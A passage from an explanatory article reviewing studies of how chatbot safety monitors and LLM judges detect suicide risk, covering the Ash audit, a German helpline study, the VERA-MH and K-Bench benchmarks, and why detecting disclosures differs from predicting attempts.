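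An auditor can reduce the work by sampling unevenly. For example, clinicians could read every conversation that scored just below the monitor's threshold and one in 50 of those with very low scores. Each risky conversation found in the second group would count as 50. Uneven sampling finds more cases per hour of reading, but a single case among the low scores changes the estimated total by 50, so the auditor still has to read many apparently harmless chats.

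The Ash audit has weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. People who share their conversations for research may trust the app more, or be less distressed, than those who refuse. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. The transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't repeat the labelling. An independent team of clinicians with secure access could check it without making the transcripts public.

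### Real transcripts from a German helpline

Crisis helplines also have real conversations about suicide in which trained people have already taken part. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 counselling histories from krisenchat, a German text service for young people. Four psychologists from the service rated each history for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan or a previous attempt. The total score put the person at low, moderate, high or very high risk.

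The researchers then had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now well out of date, rate the same histories. It answered each question 30 times, and the researchers used the majority answer. Its answers were extremely consistent. At its most predictable setting, its agreement with itself was between 0.94 and 1 (perfect agreement) for every risk level.

Its agreement with the psychologists was much worse. In the published study, the model had particular trouble recognising the most serious cases. An appendix to an earlier version, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, gives quite different results for what appear to be the same 100 histories. The table shows the share of each group that the model put at the right level, with and without worked examples in its instructions.

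| Psychologists' rating | Published, no examples | Published, with examples | Earlier version, no examples | Earlier version, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Moderate | 25% | 42% | 19% | 17% |
| High | 5% | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| Very high | 6% | 31% | 31% | 25% |

In the published version without examples, the model rated most people too low. It recognised 93% of the low-risk cases but also rated about half of everyone else as low-risk. In the earlier version, it did better on serious cases than on mild ones. The two versions may have used different settings. Either way, the claim that sensitivity falls as risk rises is less certain than it looks in the published paper.

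These percentages also understate how sensitive a monitor would be, because rating a very-high-risk person as "high" counts as a miss here but would still raise a flag in a product. But the model's reasoning was sometimes plainly wrong. In one case, it included the person's confirmation of a suicide plan but ended with the conclusion that they had not expressed current suicidal ideation.

Part of the problem may be that the model was never given a whole history. For each question, the software selected five passages of about 500 tokens. The typical person at very high risk had sent 370 messages, compared with 74 for someone at low risk, so the passages covered a much smaller share of the longer histories.

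The study's strength is that the words came from real young people in distress. But Thomas and colleagues included only female users and chose 25 people from each risk level, so the results can't show how many cases a monitor would miss in the service's normal traffic. People may also write differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot.

A companion study, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025), trained a classifier for the same helpline instead of using a general model. Three experts sorted the study's 1,348 sessions into no suicidality, suicidal ideation, and more advanced signs such as a specific method or intent. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.89 across the three groups, with 0.96 for sessions without suicidality and 0.85 and 0.87 for the other two groups.

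The study's selection method excluded some of the hardest cases. The suicidal sessions were ones that counsellors had already marked as involving suicidal ideation. For the comparison group, researchers read 500 unmarked sessions and replaced any that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. This gave them a clean comparison, but it removed the people whose risk the counsellors had not marked. A study of missed risk would have kept and counted those sessions.

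### Simulated tests of the response

The designers of a simulated conversation know where the risk is because they put it there. This avoids hidden misses, as long as the simulated users resemble real ones. Two recent benchmarks, VERA-MH and K-Bench, use this approach to test how chatbots respond to people at risk. Both also measure how well an LLM judge can substitute for clinicians, which matters for any audit like Ash's, but neither tests a separate monitor.

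In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked VERA-MH, an open-source test developed at Spring Health. Language models played ten characters with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to appropriate limits for an AI.

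The clinicians agreed with each other fairly well, with an alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, as the judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with their majority view, but it was less reliable on the most important ratings, those of high potential for harm. The clinicians' majority gave 106 such ratings, and the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested identified 82 to 90 of them, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%. An audit in which clinicians read only what such a judge flagged would miss about a fifth of the harmful behaviour.

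Running the judge more times wouldn't recover much of that loss. When Bentley and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same conversations, its agreement with itself ranged from 0.92 to 0.98. If Ash's judge is similarly consistent, four runs are closer to one independent judgment than to four, and the judge will usually miss the same risks in every run.

Clinicians judged that a chatbot had overlooked the risk entirely in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53% they criticised it for not asking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe.

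The simulated users were the weakest part of the test. Clinicians rated how these users communicated as only somewhat realistic. Each user had instructions on how open to be about their thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of that openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. This makes it hard to tell how chatbots would do with people who reveal very little, and an audit of real conversations is most likely to miss those same people. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training.

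*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is larger and covers more kinds of risk. It tested 33 language models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated patients, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Forty of the patients had none of these risks. On 151 conversations that clinicians had also rated, GPT-4o matched their consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%.

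Those averages include many easy items. The judge matched the clinicians every time on whether the chatbot had recognised and interpreted the risk, but the models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on this, so a judge that always gave full marks would have done almost as well. Answers varied more on the severity of suicide risk, where the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time and clinicians agreed with each other 65.7% of the time. The 94.2% may also be slightly too high, because it covers all 151 conversations, apparently including those the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions.

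On this benchmark, the models differed most in how well they explored a risk once it came up. Scores for this ranged from 22 to 93 and averaged 80. These results, like VERA-MH's, suggest that chatbots now have more trouble asking the right questions than noticing that something is wrong.

Vowels and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated patients by comparing the patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a mental-health chatbot, and found considerable overlap. But the studies behind those real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only the simulated patients with no risk and can't show whether the suicidal ones sound like real suicidal people. K-Bench also tests models directly rather than finished products, which may add a monitor, a memory or a human reviewer.

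Simulated tests can stop being informative as models improve. When Stamatis and colleagues ran four older benchmarks alongside their audit, every model scored close to 100% on two of them. They also ran Ash without its monitor in those tests, so only the audit of real conversations provides evidence about the two safeguards together. Vowels and colleagues plan to add harder test conversations. They keep their conversations private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

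### Detecting a disclosure is not predicting an attempt

None of these studies measures whether a flag predicts a suicide attempt. The Ash audit checked whether a conversation contained suicidal ideation or self-injury. The scale in the German study counts risk factors and doesn't estimate a person's probability of suicide. The "prediction" in Thomas's title refers to a classifier predicting the label that experts would give a session, not what the person does afterwards.

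Suppose 10,000 users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a month, and 50 of them later attempt suicide. Another 30 users attempt suicide without ever mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. A monitor that detected every disclosure and raised no false alarms would score perfectly on all the tests above. As a predictor of attempts, it would have a sensitivity of 63% (50 of the 80 users who attempted suicide) and a positive predictive value of 0.5% (50 of the 10,000 users it flagged).

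Clinicians can't predict suicide attempts well either. According to the research that Vowels and colleagues review, clinicians' estimates are better than chance, but no method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough to rely on. A monitor can still be useful without predicting attempts, because someone who says they want to die needs a response whether or not they would have made an attempt.

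To test prediction, researchers would have to follow users for months and find out what happened to them, including those the monitor never flagged. The monitor's successes would distort the results. If a flag led to a phone call that stopped someone from attempting suicide, researchers would count that flag as a false alarm.
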